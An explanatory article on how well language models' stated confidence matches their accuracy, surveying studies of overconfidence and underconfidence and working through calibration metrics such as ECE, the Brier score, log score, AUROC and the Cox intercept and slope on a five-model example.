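# Calibration of expressed uncertainty in fine-tuned language models, and how to measure it

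## What does it mean for a model's stated confidence to be calibrated?

A language model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. A model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. One remedy is to have the model state its confidence in each answer, either as a percentage or with a word such as "probably". The percentage helps a reader only if it is calibrated. Weather forecasters and psychologists used the idea of calibration long before anyone applied it to language models.

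Training a model to express doubt may make its stated percentages accurate, make it express doubt about everything, or reduce its overconfidence without eliminating it. These outcomes can look alike in a handful of conversations, so telling them apart takes careful definitions and a fair number of test questions.

### Stated confidence and two other signals

Expressed uncertainty is anything in a model's output that indicates how likely its answer is to be right, whether in numbers or in words. Stated confidence is expressed uncertainty in the form of a number, which researchers usually get by asking the model for it. In *ConfidenceBench*, a test of 15 models, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prompted for a whole number from 0 to 100 with each multiple-choice answer and explained that 25 means a random guess among four options.

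*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stated confidence from two other quantities that are also called confidence. The first is calculated from token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and before each token it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model would write exactly that answer. This calculation needs access to the model's internals, which companies often withhold. The second quantity is agreement across repeated answers. If a model answers the same question twenty times and fourteen of the answers are "Canberra", agreement is 70%. Anyone can measure this, but it takes twenty times as much computation as a single answer.

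Within one model, some of these signals can be better calibrated than others. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. It measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), the average distance between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. Before any fine-tuning, the models' token probabilities had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10, while their stated percentages had an ECE between 0.17 and 0.52. The researchers asked about each of the four options separately, so the four percentages did not have to add up to 100. This makes the comparison a little unfair to the percentages, but the results still show that well-calibrated token probabilities do not guarantee well-calibrated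 percentages.

When the model states its confidence also matters. In most studies, it gives a percentage with its answer or just after it. *Position* (2026) describes a variant called question-conditioned calibration, in which the model estimates its chance of answering correctly before it attempts the question.

### Calibrated, overconfident, underconfident

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and states 80% confidence in each. If 80 of them are right, the model is calibrated on those answers. If 60 are right, it is overconfident, and its signed gap (mean stated confidence minus accuracy) is +20 percentage points. If 95 are right, it is underconfident, with a gap of −15 points.

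The full definition requires that, at every confidence level *c*, a share *c* of the answers given with that confidence be correct. This is stricter than requiring a signed gap of zero between average confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model states 90% confidence for half of its answers and 50% for the other half, but is right 70% of the time in each half. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the signed gap is zero, but the model is overconfident in the first half and underconfident in the second.

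Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single wrong answer given with 80% confidence doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, because a calibrated model gets about one in five such answers wrong.

### Three forms of overcaution

Caution is appropriate when a model is likely to be wrong. A model is overcautious when its accuracy doesn't warrant the caution it expresses, whether by stating a low numerical confidence, hedging in words, or not answering.

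A model is underconfident when its stated confidence is lower than its accuracy. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested o3 on GSM8K, a set of simple school mathematics problems. The model got 96.7% of them right, but its average stated confidence was 84%.

Hedging expresses doubt with words such as "I think" or "possibly". Readers act on these words, so hedging a correct answer can discourage them from relying on it. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), participants saw the opening words of an answer to a trivia question and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. About 90% chose to look it up when those words expressed doubt, while nearly 90% relied on a plain statement with no marker of confidence.

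Abstention, or declining to answer, is the hardest of the three to score because an unanswered question is neither right nor wrong. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a random guess at 25%, reasoning that dropping refusals would make the models that refuse most on difficult questions look better than they are. The smallest GPT-5 model refused 18.7% of their questions. Many refusals were on copyright grounds, in response to questions about the exact wording of well-known books, so a refusal does not always indicate doubt. The Claude and Gemini 3.1 models almost never refused and gave lower percentages instead.

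### Calibration and discrimination

A model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Another model might state 90% confidence in half of its answers and 30% in the other half, and be right at exactly those rates. It is also perfectly calibrated and 60% accurate overall, but users can tell from its percentages which answers are more likely to be wrong.

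This second quality is called discrimination. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always gives 60% scores 0.5, which is chance level, while the model with two levels scores 0.81.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse combination, bad calibration with some discrimination, in research mathematics. In August 2026, the researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsettled conjectures from geometric analysis, keeping only those where it gave itself at least an even chance of success. The model put a probability on each one and then tried to settle it. After an audit, 87 problems remained. The average forecast was 62%, but the model settled only 9 of the 87, or 10%. The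 AUROC was nevertheless 0.71, as the model solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. The 0.71 is a rough figure because there were only nine successes, several of which rested on related proofs, but the forecasts did carry information about which problems to try first.

Anyone with enough past results can correct miscalibration by relabelling, for instance by reading this model's "62%" as "about 10%". But relabelling cannot create discrimination, because right and wrong answers that had the same number before will still have the same number afterwards.

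### Fine-tuning

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the standard ways to adapt a base model to a task.

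In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts and the outputs they want, and training raises the probability of those outputs token by token. Teaching a model to state its confidence this way requires examples that already include a confidence level, such as a question followed by an answer and "Confidence: 60%", so someone has to decide the right number for each example.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs instead of copying example answers, a scoring procedure gives each output a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on what the reward measures. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model trained to predict their preferences provides the reward. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer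 and typically gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Neither reward explicitly measures calibration. Uncertainty training is fine-tuning on examples or rewards that concern expressed uncertainty.

### Where models start

Without uncertainty training, models tend to state confidence near the top of the scale. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Han and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 got 8% of the questions right with an average stated confidence of 93%. On the easy GSM8K problems, the same model stated 100% confidence almost every time. By August 2025, calibration errors on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) leaderboard ranged from 34 to 89 points, and no model scored much above 25% accuracy.

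People are overconfident too, but less so than language models. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, generated new reasoning questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Five models, up to o1, overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 points. Human participants, who were right 66% of the time, overestimated theirs by 4 points. The weaker models were about as confident as the stronger ones, so the differences in overconfidence came mainly from differences in accuracy. Small models can be very poorly calibrated. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, measured an ECE of 0.49 and 0.57 for two models of three billion parameters on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge.

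Some of this comes from ordinary fine-tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions (fine-tuned to follow requests in a chat). The tuned versions were slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. The ECE of token probabilities rose by 0.16 on average, and the average ECE of stated percentages rose from 0.39 to 0.61. The tuned models also gave an answer a higher percentage when it appeared as their own than when the identical answer appeared in the user's message, by 18 points on average.

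Human preferences are one plausible source of models' overconfidence. Zhou and colleagues fed short answers to a public reward model, which gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and answers that expressed doubt an average of −1.86. In the human comparisons used to train such reward models, they found a small but consistent bias against doubt and no preference for emphatic certainty. Doubtful phrases appeared in 5.0% of rejected texts and 4.5% of chosen ones. A reward model can turn a slight preference into a strong penalty, though the models and datasets studied date from 2023.

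Rewarding only correctness also raises confidence. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on mathematics with a reward for right answers only. Its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the overconfident part of its calibration error grew from 0.31 to 0.36. They attribute the rise in confidence to the reward, which is highest when the model puts all of its probability on one correct answer and gives no credit for keeping alternatives open. This explanation concerns the probability of writing an answer, so it applies to stated percentages only as far as they follow the token probabilities.

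Overconfidence varies with the difficulty of the questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79% for 11 models tested on six sets of questions. The models were most overconfident on difficult sets and were underconfident on easy ones. To vary only difficulty, the researchers asked models to guess a person's age at death, given sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess would fall within a certain number of years. With a margin of one year, models stated 34% on average, and the true chance was 10%. With a margin of twenty years, they stated 81%, and the true chance was 92%. Confidence rose with the wider margin, but by less than the true chance did. Psychologists have known the same pattern in people since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect.

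Whether a model appears overconfident or overcautious can depend on the choice of questions. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), signed gaps for twelve models on standard tasks ranged from −3 points, for a Claude model, to +41. On hard tasks, all twelve were overconfident, by 20 to 63 points.

### The leading models of late 2026

Outside researchers have published calibration figures for several recent models, each with its own task and method. Developers' documents also discuss reliability, but often in terms other than calibration. For example, Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly improved over its predecessor, but a model can make fewer false statements and still be just as overconfident about the ones that remain.

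The broadest comparison is ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test from July 2026, which used 200 unpublished questions and three runs per model. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.07, GPT-5 0.07 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.09, close to the 0.05 of a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Opus 4.6 was mildly underconfident on all four types of question. The small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was much less well calibrated despite being new, with an ECE of 0.34. The test is small, and a quarter of its questions could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models often stated 25% confidence on these questions, which is the figure the prompt suggests for a guess.

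Newer models look worse in some studies and better in others. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covers models that answer questions as agents, taking a series of steps on their own, under "clean" and buried-evidence conditions. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) covers a different task, deciding whether a text contains made-up claims.

| Model | Task | Signed gap (points) | Source |
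|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Answering questions, clean | +2 | *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* |
| Claude Fable 5 | Answering questions, buried evidence | +8 | *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Answering questions | about +16 | *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* |
| GPT-6 Sol | Detecting hallucinations | +16 | *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* |
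| GPT-6 Luna | Detecting hallucinations | +18 | *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Settling open conjectures | +51 | Khaitan and colleagues |

The two figures for Fable 5 are derived from its published results by confidence band, and each is based on about 120 answers. They don't show that when Fable 5 stated a confidence between 80% and 89%, it was right only 65% of the time, in both conditions. A similar breakdown would reveal little about GPT-5.6 Sol, because it stated a confidence between 90% and 100% for almost every answer.

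The tasks in the table differ too much for it to serve as a ranking. Among the specialised judging models in the hallucination study, the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in the gap and the choice of model 15%. Discrimination also depends on the task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to identify an author by age. Average stated confidence was 68% for Fable 5, 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the correlations between confidence and correctness were +0.12, −0.02 and −0.14 respectively. On that task, stated confidence depended more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right.

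### Partial updating

Uncertainty training usually begins with a model whose confidence is too high on hard questions and varies too little with difficulty. In partial updating, the model's stated confidence moves only part of the way from its earlier level to the calibrated one. For example, a model with 60% accuracy might lower its average confidence from 90% to 75%.

In that example, training closed 15 of the 30 points between confidence and accuracy, so the fraction of the gap closed, λ, is 0.5. A λ of 0 means no change, 1 means that average confidence equals accuracy, and anything above 1 means that the model has become underconfident on average. The model at 75% is still overconfident by 15 points, though someone who remembers it at 90% will find it noticeably more doubtful and may call it cautious. Calculating λ requires the model's confidence both before and after training, measured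 on questions of the same difficulty, because switching to easier questions can shrink the gap by 15 points without any training.

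## Which numbers measure calibration, and what does each miss?

Every measure of calibration uses each answer's stated confidence and whether the answer was correct. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that most benchmarks already supply both. They found no calibration figures in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

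The confidence values used to calculate calibration scores can be unreliable. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence as a whole number, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between the three ranged from −0.07 to +0.25, so the same models would get different calibration scores depending on how the researcher asked, and changing the scoring formula would not fix this.

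*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) counts 82 major metrics. Studies of language models mostly use a few of them, and models with very different faults can get the same value on any one.

### One test, five models

Suppose a test has 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones. A model gets 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right, for a total of 600 out of 1,000. Five versions of this model give identical answers and differ only in the confidence they state.

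| Model | Confidence on easy questions | Confidence on hard questions | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Half updated | 92.5% | 57.5% | 75% |
| Overcautious | 75% | 15% | 45% |
| Constant | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Calibrated | 90% | 30% | 60% |

On each kind of question, the half-updated model's stated confidence is exactly midway between the untrained model's and the calibrated model's. The overcautious model's confidence is 15 points too low on both kinds. The constant model's stated confidence always equals its overall accuracy.

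### Reliability diagram and signed gap

To draw a reliability diagram, a researcher sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. Each bin *b* has a mean confidence and an accuracy:

$$\mathrm{conf}_b = \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i \in b} c_i \qquad \mathrm{acc}_b = \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i \in b} y_i$$

Here *c* is the stated confidence in an answer, *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *n* is the number of answers in the bin. The diagram has one point per bin, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

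The untrained model has one point just below the diagonal, at 95% confidence and 90% accuracy, and one far below it, at 85% and 30%. Both of the overcautious model's points are above the diagonal. The calibrated model has two points on the diagonal, and the constant model has one, at 60%.

That single point looks as good as the calibrated model's two, unless the diagram also shows the spread of stated values, for example in a histogram underneath. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) describes a real case in a small model that answers questions about images. The model's stated confidence fell into one bin and had an AUROC of 0.49 for detecting errors, compared with 0.92 for a confidence signal taken from inside the model. The reliability diagrams for the two signals were indistinguishable.

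The signed gap is the average of confidence minus outcome over all answers:

$$\text{signed gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)$$

The gap is +30 points for the untrained model, +15 for the half-updated one and −15 for the overcautious one. (Lane's version subtracts confidence from accuracy, so a negative value there means overconfidence.) Opposite errors cancel, so the gap is zero for the constant model, whose confidence is 30 points too low on easy questions and 30 too high on hard ones. It is also zero for a model that states 70% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones.

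### Expected calibration error

ECE prevents cancellation between bins by taking the absolute distance in each bin before averaging:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

For the half-updated model, the distances are 2.5 points on easy questions and 27.5 on hard ones. Each bin holds half of the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.025 + 0.5 × 0.275 = 0.15. For the overcautious model, both distances are 15 points, so ECE is again 0.15. A paper that reports only ECE would make these two models look equally well calibrated, although one needs to lower its confidence and the other to raise it.

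ECE is never smaller than the size of the signed gap. The two are equal when every bin is off in the same direction, as in the untrained, half-updated and overcautious models. If ECE is clearly larger than the gap, the model is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

The constant model has an ECE of 0, because all its answers fall in one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 60%. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, reports ECE only alongside the Brier score and AUROC.

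ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model states 81% confidence for half of its answers and is right 95% of the time, and states 89% for the rest and is right 75% of the time. With bins ten points wide, all the answers fall in the 80–90% bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so ECE is 0. With bins five points wide, the two groups fall in separate bins and ECE is 0.14. Lane lists further problems, including jumps in ECE when a single answer crosses the edge of a bin. Small test sets also distort ECE, usually upwards.

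### The Brier score, and why it is proper

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A correct answer stated with 90% confidence contributes 0.01, and a wrong one contributes 0.81. (The original definition adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, right and wrong, which doubles every value.)

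The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score only by stating its true probability of being right. If that probability is *p* and the model states *c*, the expected score is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = c^2 - 2pc + p$$
$$= (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on *c*, and the first is zero only when *c* equals *p*. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) calls the first term the divergence, the expected penalty for stating *c* when the true probability is *p*.

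Most intuitive scores, such as the mean absolute difference between confidence and outcome, lack this property. The expected value of that difference is *p* + *c*(1 − 2*p*), which is linear in *c*, so a model minimizes it by stating 100% when *p* is above one half and 0% when it is below. In the example, the calibrated model has a mean absolute difference of 0.30, but a model that states 100% on easy questions and 0% on hard ones does better, with 0.20. The Brier score ranks them correctly, with 0.15 for the calibrated model and 0.20 for the other.

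### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score combines calibration, discrimination and the mix of right and wrong answers in one number. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them. If all answers in a group *k* share the same stated confidence, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

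where *a* with a subscript is the accuracy in a group and *a* with a bar is overall accuracy. Meteorologists call the first two terms reliability and resolution. The names can confuse newcomers, because a large "reliability" term is bad.

In the example, uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all five models. The discrimination term is 0.09 for the four models that state different values for easy and hard questions, because accuracy is 30 points from the overall 60% in each group. For the constant model it is zero. The five models therefore split up as follows:

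| Model | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.153 | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.303 |
| Half updated | 0.038 | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.188 |
| Overcautious | 0.023 | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.173 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Calibrated | 0 | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.150 |

The uncertainty term is also the Brier score of a model that always states its overall accuracy, so it is a natural benchmark. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful only if its Brier score is below that level. The untrained model fails this test, with a score of 0.303 against a benchmark of 0.240. A reader who took its percentages at face value would be worse off than one who assumed 60% for every answer, even though the percentages contain information about which answers are right.

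The overcautious model has a slightly better Brier score than the half-updated one, despite an identical ECE, because squaring gives more weight to one error of 27.5 points than to two errors of 15. But the score doesn't show the direction of the errors. An overcautious model that stated 70.5% and 10.5% would score 0.188, the same as the half-updated model.

Ghosh and colleagues' data contain something close to the constant model. On 842 questions with several confidence signals, they compared stated confidence, derived from the verbal labels and then calibrated, with agreement among ten sampled answers. The models were right on 28% of these questions.

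| Signal | ECE (10 bins) | Discrimination term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had a better ECE than agreement but a worse Brier score. It stayed near the overall accuracy, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set it never exceeded 50%. Agreement was less well calibrated but separated right from wrong answers about twice as well, which more than offset its poorer calibration in the Brier score.

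When every answer has a different confidence value, each group in the split contains one answer and the miscalibration term becomes the whole score, as Lane notes. Language models that state whole percentages mostly avoid this problem, but researchers with finer values have to bin them, and the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the score. The uncertainty term can also differ between models, because it depends on how often each model's own answers are right. A model that got every question wrong and stated 0% each time would have a perfect Brier score of 0, so researchers have to report accuracy alongside the score.

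### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score, which machine-learning researchers also call negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy, is the other common proper scoring rule:

$$\text{log score} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\,y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\,\right]$$

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the confidence if the answer is correct, or of one minus the confidence if it is wrong. With natural logarithms, the calibrated model scores 0.468, the overcautious one 0.540, the half-updated one 0.547, the constant one 0.673 and the untrained one 0.861. The order is the same as for the Brier score, but the half-updated and overcautious models are almost level.

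The split into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty also applies here, because Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended it to strictly proper scores in general. The method in *Calibration in Context* (2026) calculates the score three times, first with the stated confidences, then with each confidence replaced by the actual accuracy at that level, and then with every confidence replaced by the overall accuracy. The first score minus the second is the miscalibration, which is 0.861 − 0.468 = 0.393 for the untrained model.

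The two rules differ most in how heavily they penalize confident wrong answers. The Brier penalty for a wrong answer is at most 1. The logarithmic penalty is 4.6 for a wrong answer stated with 99% confidence, 6.9 at 99.9%, and infinite at 100%. Language models sometimes state 100% confidence, as o1 did on nearly every school mathematics problem, so a single mistake can make the average infinite. Researchers usually cap confidence just below 100%, but the score then depends on the cap. If 40 of 1,000 answers are wrong and were stated with 100% confidence, raising the cap from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.09 to the average penalty, which is more than the difference between the half-updated and the calibrated model.

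Errors in the answer key cause the same problem. If a benchmark marks a right answer as wrong, a model that was justifiably certain takes the full penalty. The steep penalty suits uses in which a confident mistake is far worse than a hesitant one, but the Brier score is safer for a benchmark whose answer key is wrong on a few per cent of questions.

### AUROC

AUROC ignores the size of the stated values and uses only their order:

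$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

where *c*⁺ is the confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer and *c*⁻ the confidence in a randomly chosen wrong one. In the example, 450 of the correct answers are to easy questions and 150 to hard ones, while 50 of the wrong answers are to easy questions and 350 to hard ones. That makes 600 × 400 = 240,000 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. In four of the five models, the correct answer has higher confidence in 450 × 350 = 157,500 pairs. Both answers have the same confidence in another 75,000 pairs, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 7,500. AUROC is (157,500 + 37,500) / 240,000 = 0.81. For the constant model every pair is a tie, and AUROC is 0.5.

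Ties matter for language models, which tend to repeat a few round numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the formula without its second term. Taken literally, that version would assign 0.66 to the four models and 0, far below chance, to the constant model. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021) count each tie as one half in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, a paper about medical predictions.

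AUROC is 0.81 for the untrained, half-updated, overcautious and calibrated models. It doesn't measure calibration, because it stays the same under any change that keeps the order of the stated values. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives a practical example with two models that predict heart disease. In data on two million British patients, their AUROCs were 0.771 and 0.776, but the second model overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the first.

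The mix of questions also affects AUROC. On the 500 easy questions alone, each of the five models states the same confidence for every answer, so its AUROC is 0.5. The models' stated confidence separates easy questions from hard ones but does not separate right answers from wrong ones among questions of the same difficulty. An AUROC of 0.81 on a mixed test could be much lower on a test of uniform difficulty.

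### The Cox intercept and slope

In 1958 the statistician David Cox proposed checking predictions with a regression, and medical researchers still use his method widely. It works in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *c* is

$$\operatorname{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

which is 0 for 50%, 2.2 for 90%, 4.6 for 99% and −2.2 for 10%. The regression fits a straight line between the log-odds of the stated confidence and the log-odds of actually being right:

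$$\operatorname{logit} P(y=1) = a + b\,\operatorname{logit}(c)$$

A calibrated model has an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1.

With only two levels of confidence, the slope is the difference between the log-odds of the two accuracies divided by the difference between the log-odds of the two confidence levels. The log-odds of 90% and 30% accuracy are 2.20 and −0.85, which are 3.04 apart. The untrained model's confidence levels of 95% and 85% have log-odds of 2.94 and 1.73, which are 1.21 apart. Its slope is 3.04 / 1.21 = 2.52, so accuracy varies about two and a half times as much as confidence on the log-odds scale. The half-updated model has a slope of 1.38 and the overcautious one 1.07. The constant model has no slope because its confidence never varies.

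A slope above 1 means that confidence is not spread out enough, and a slope below 1 means that it is too extreme. Some medical papers, such as *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, call these cases "underconfident" and "overconfident". They use the words to describe spread, whereas most work on language models uses them to describe the average level of confidence. The untrained model would be underconfident in the medical sense, even though its mean confidence is 30 points too high.

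The slope is not useful alone because it can miss predictions that are all too high or too low by the same amount. The overcautious model's slope of 1.07 is close to ideal, yet every one of its percentages is 15 points too low. In *Validation of clinical prediction models*, Stevens and Poppe (2019) added 30 mm Hg to every prediction from a blood-pressure formula, which made the predictions far too high, but the slope remained 1.015. Cox himself described the slope as a measure of spread. In a sample of 33 medical papers that reported the slope, Stevens and Poppe found 17 that used it as their only measure of calibration.

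A jointly fitted intercept *a* is a poor measure of the average level it is meant to show, because it is the log-odds of being right at a stated confidence of 50%, where logit(*c*) is zero. The untrained model never states anything near 50%, so its joint intercept of −5.21 is an extrapolation. A model can also be overconfident with a joint intercept of 0. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5, it would be right 75% of the time when it states 90%, and 91% when it states 99%.

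Pavlou and colleagues therefore fix the slope at 1 and fit only the intercept, a quantity known as calibration in the large:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(y=1) = a + \operatorname{logit}(c)$$

Sources disagree about what the sign of the intercept means. Pavlou and colleagues state that a negative value means the predictions are too high on average, and Van Calster and colleagues agree. Lane's review and *Natural language processing in low back pain and spine diseases*, a review of medical software, use the opposite convention, in which a positive intercept indicates overconfidence.

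The regression itself settles the matter. Fitting by maximum likelihood chooses *a* so that the adjusted confidences average out to the accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+\operatorname{logit}(c_i))}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

At *a* = 0, the left side is the mean stated confidence, and it rises as *a* rises. If the mean confidence is above the accuracy, *a* must be negative to bring the left side down, so a negative intercept means overconfidence on average. For a model that states 90% every time and is right 60% of the time, *a* = logit(0.6) − logit(0.9) = 0.41 − 2.20 = −1.79. The sign would be reversed only in a regression that swapped confidence and correctness, which Lane's does not.

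The mix-up can reverse a study's conclusion. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* reports an intercept of −1.83 and concludes that its model underestimates risk. It also reports an ECE of 0.341, while only 14.7% of the women had the condition. Predictions that are too low can contribute at most 0.147 to ECE, since no predicted risk is below zero. If ECE has its usual meaning, predictions that are too high must contribute at least the other 0.194. The average prediction would then be above 14.7%, as the negative intercept implies.

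In the example, the intercept with slope fixed at 1 is −1.90 for the untrained model, −0.87 for the half-updated one and +0.95 for the overcautious one. It is 0 for both the calibrated model and the constant one.

Even a perfect intercept and slope do not guarantee calibration, as Van Calster and colleagues warn. Suppose a model states 20%, 50% and 80% equally often and is right 30%, 30% and 90% of the time. The fitted line has an intercept of exactly 0 and a slope of exactly 1 because the errors cancel out, yet the model is off by 10 or 20 percentage points at every level and has an ECE of 0.13. A straight line cannot capture errors that change direction in this way, but a reliability diagram would show them. Stated values of 0% and 100% also have to be capped before the regression because their log-odds are infinite.

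### Over-extremity and over-prediction

Psychologists use the same equation, which they call the linear-in-log-odds model, to describe how people misjudge probabilities. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) writes α for the slope and β for the intercept. When α is below 1, the judgements are over-extreme, meaning too close to 0% and 100%. When β is below 0, they are over-predictions, meaning too high across the whole range.

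Distorting calibrated confidences of 90% and 30% shows the difference. Adding 1 to their log-odds turns them into 96% and 54%. Both rise, which is over-prediction (β = −1). Doubling their log-odds turns them into 99% and 16%. Both move away from 50%, which is over-extremity (α = 0.5). On easy questions alone, 96% and 99% would both look like ordinary overconfidence. Distinguishing the two errors clearly requires questions with a true chance of success below one half.

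The untrained model's probabilities are too high and vary too little, whereas people's tend to be too extreme. In an experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, 300 novices judged the probability that images showed cancerous white blood cells. At first, nearly half of their judgements were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher, and α was about 0.29. One group then saw an image classifier's cautious probabilities after each judgement. When this group later worked without the classifier, its α was 0.55. With those average values, a judgement of 95% corresponded to a true probability of roughly 73% before and 83% after.

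The miscalibration term of that group's Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041, so their calibration improved, but the term doesn't show how. The fitted α shows that their estimates had become less extreme. Their discrimination did not improve clearly more than that of the other groups, so most of the change was probably in how they used the scale.

A model can make both errors at once. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts blocked coronary arteries. When doctors tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, it had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, so its predicted risks were too high on average and also too extreme.

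### Telling the five models apart

| Model | Signed gap (points) | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC | Intercept (slope fixed at 1) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | +30 | 0.30 | 0.303 | 0.861 | 0.81 | −1.90 | 2.52 |
| Half updated | +15 | 0.15 | 0.188 | 0.547 | 0.81 | −0.87 | 1.38 |
| Overcautious | −15 | 0.15 | 0.173 | 0.540 | 0.81 | +0.95 | 1.07 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.50 | 0 | undefined |
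| Calibrated | 0 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.468 | 0.81 | 0 | 1.00 |

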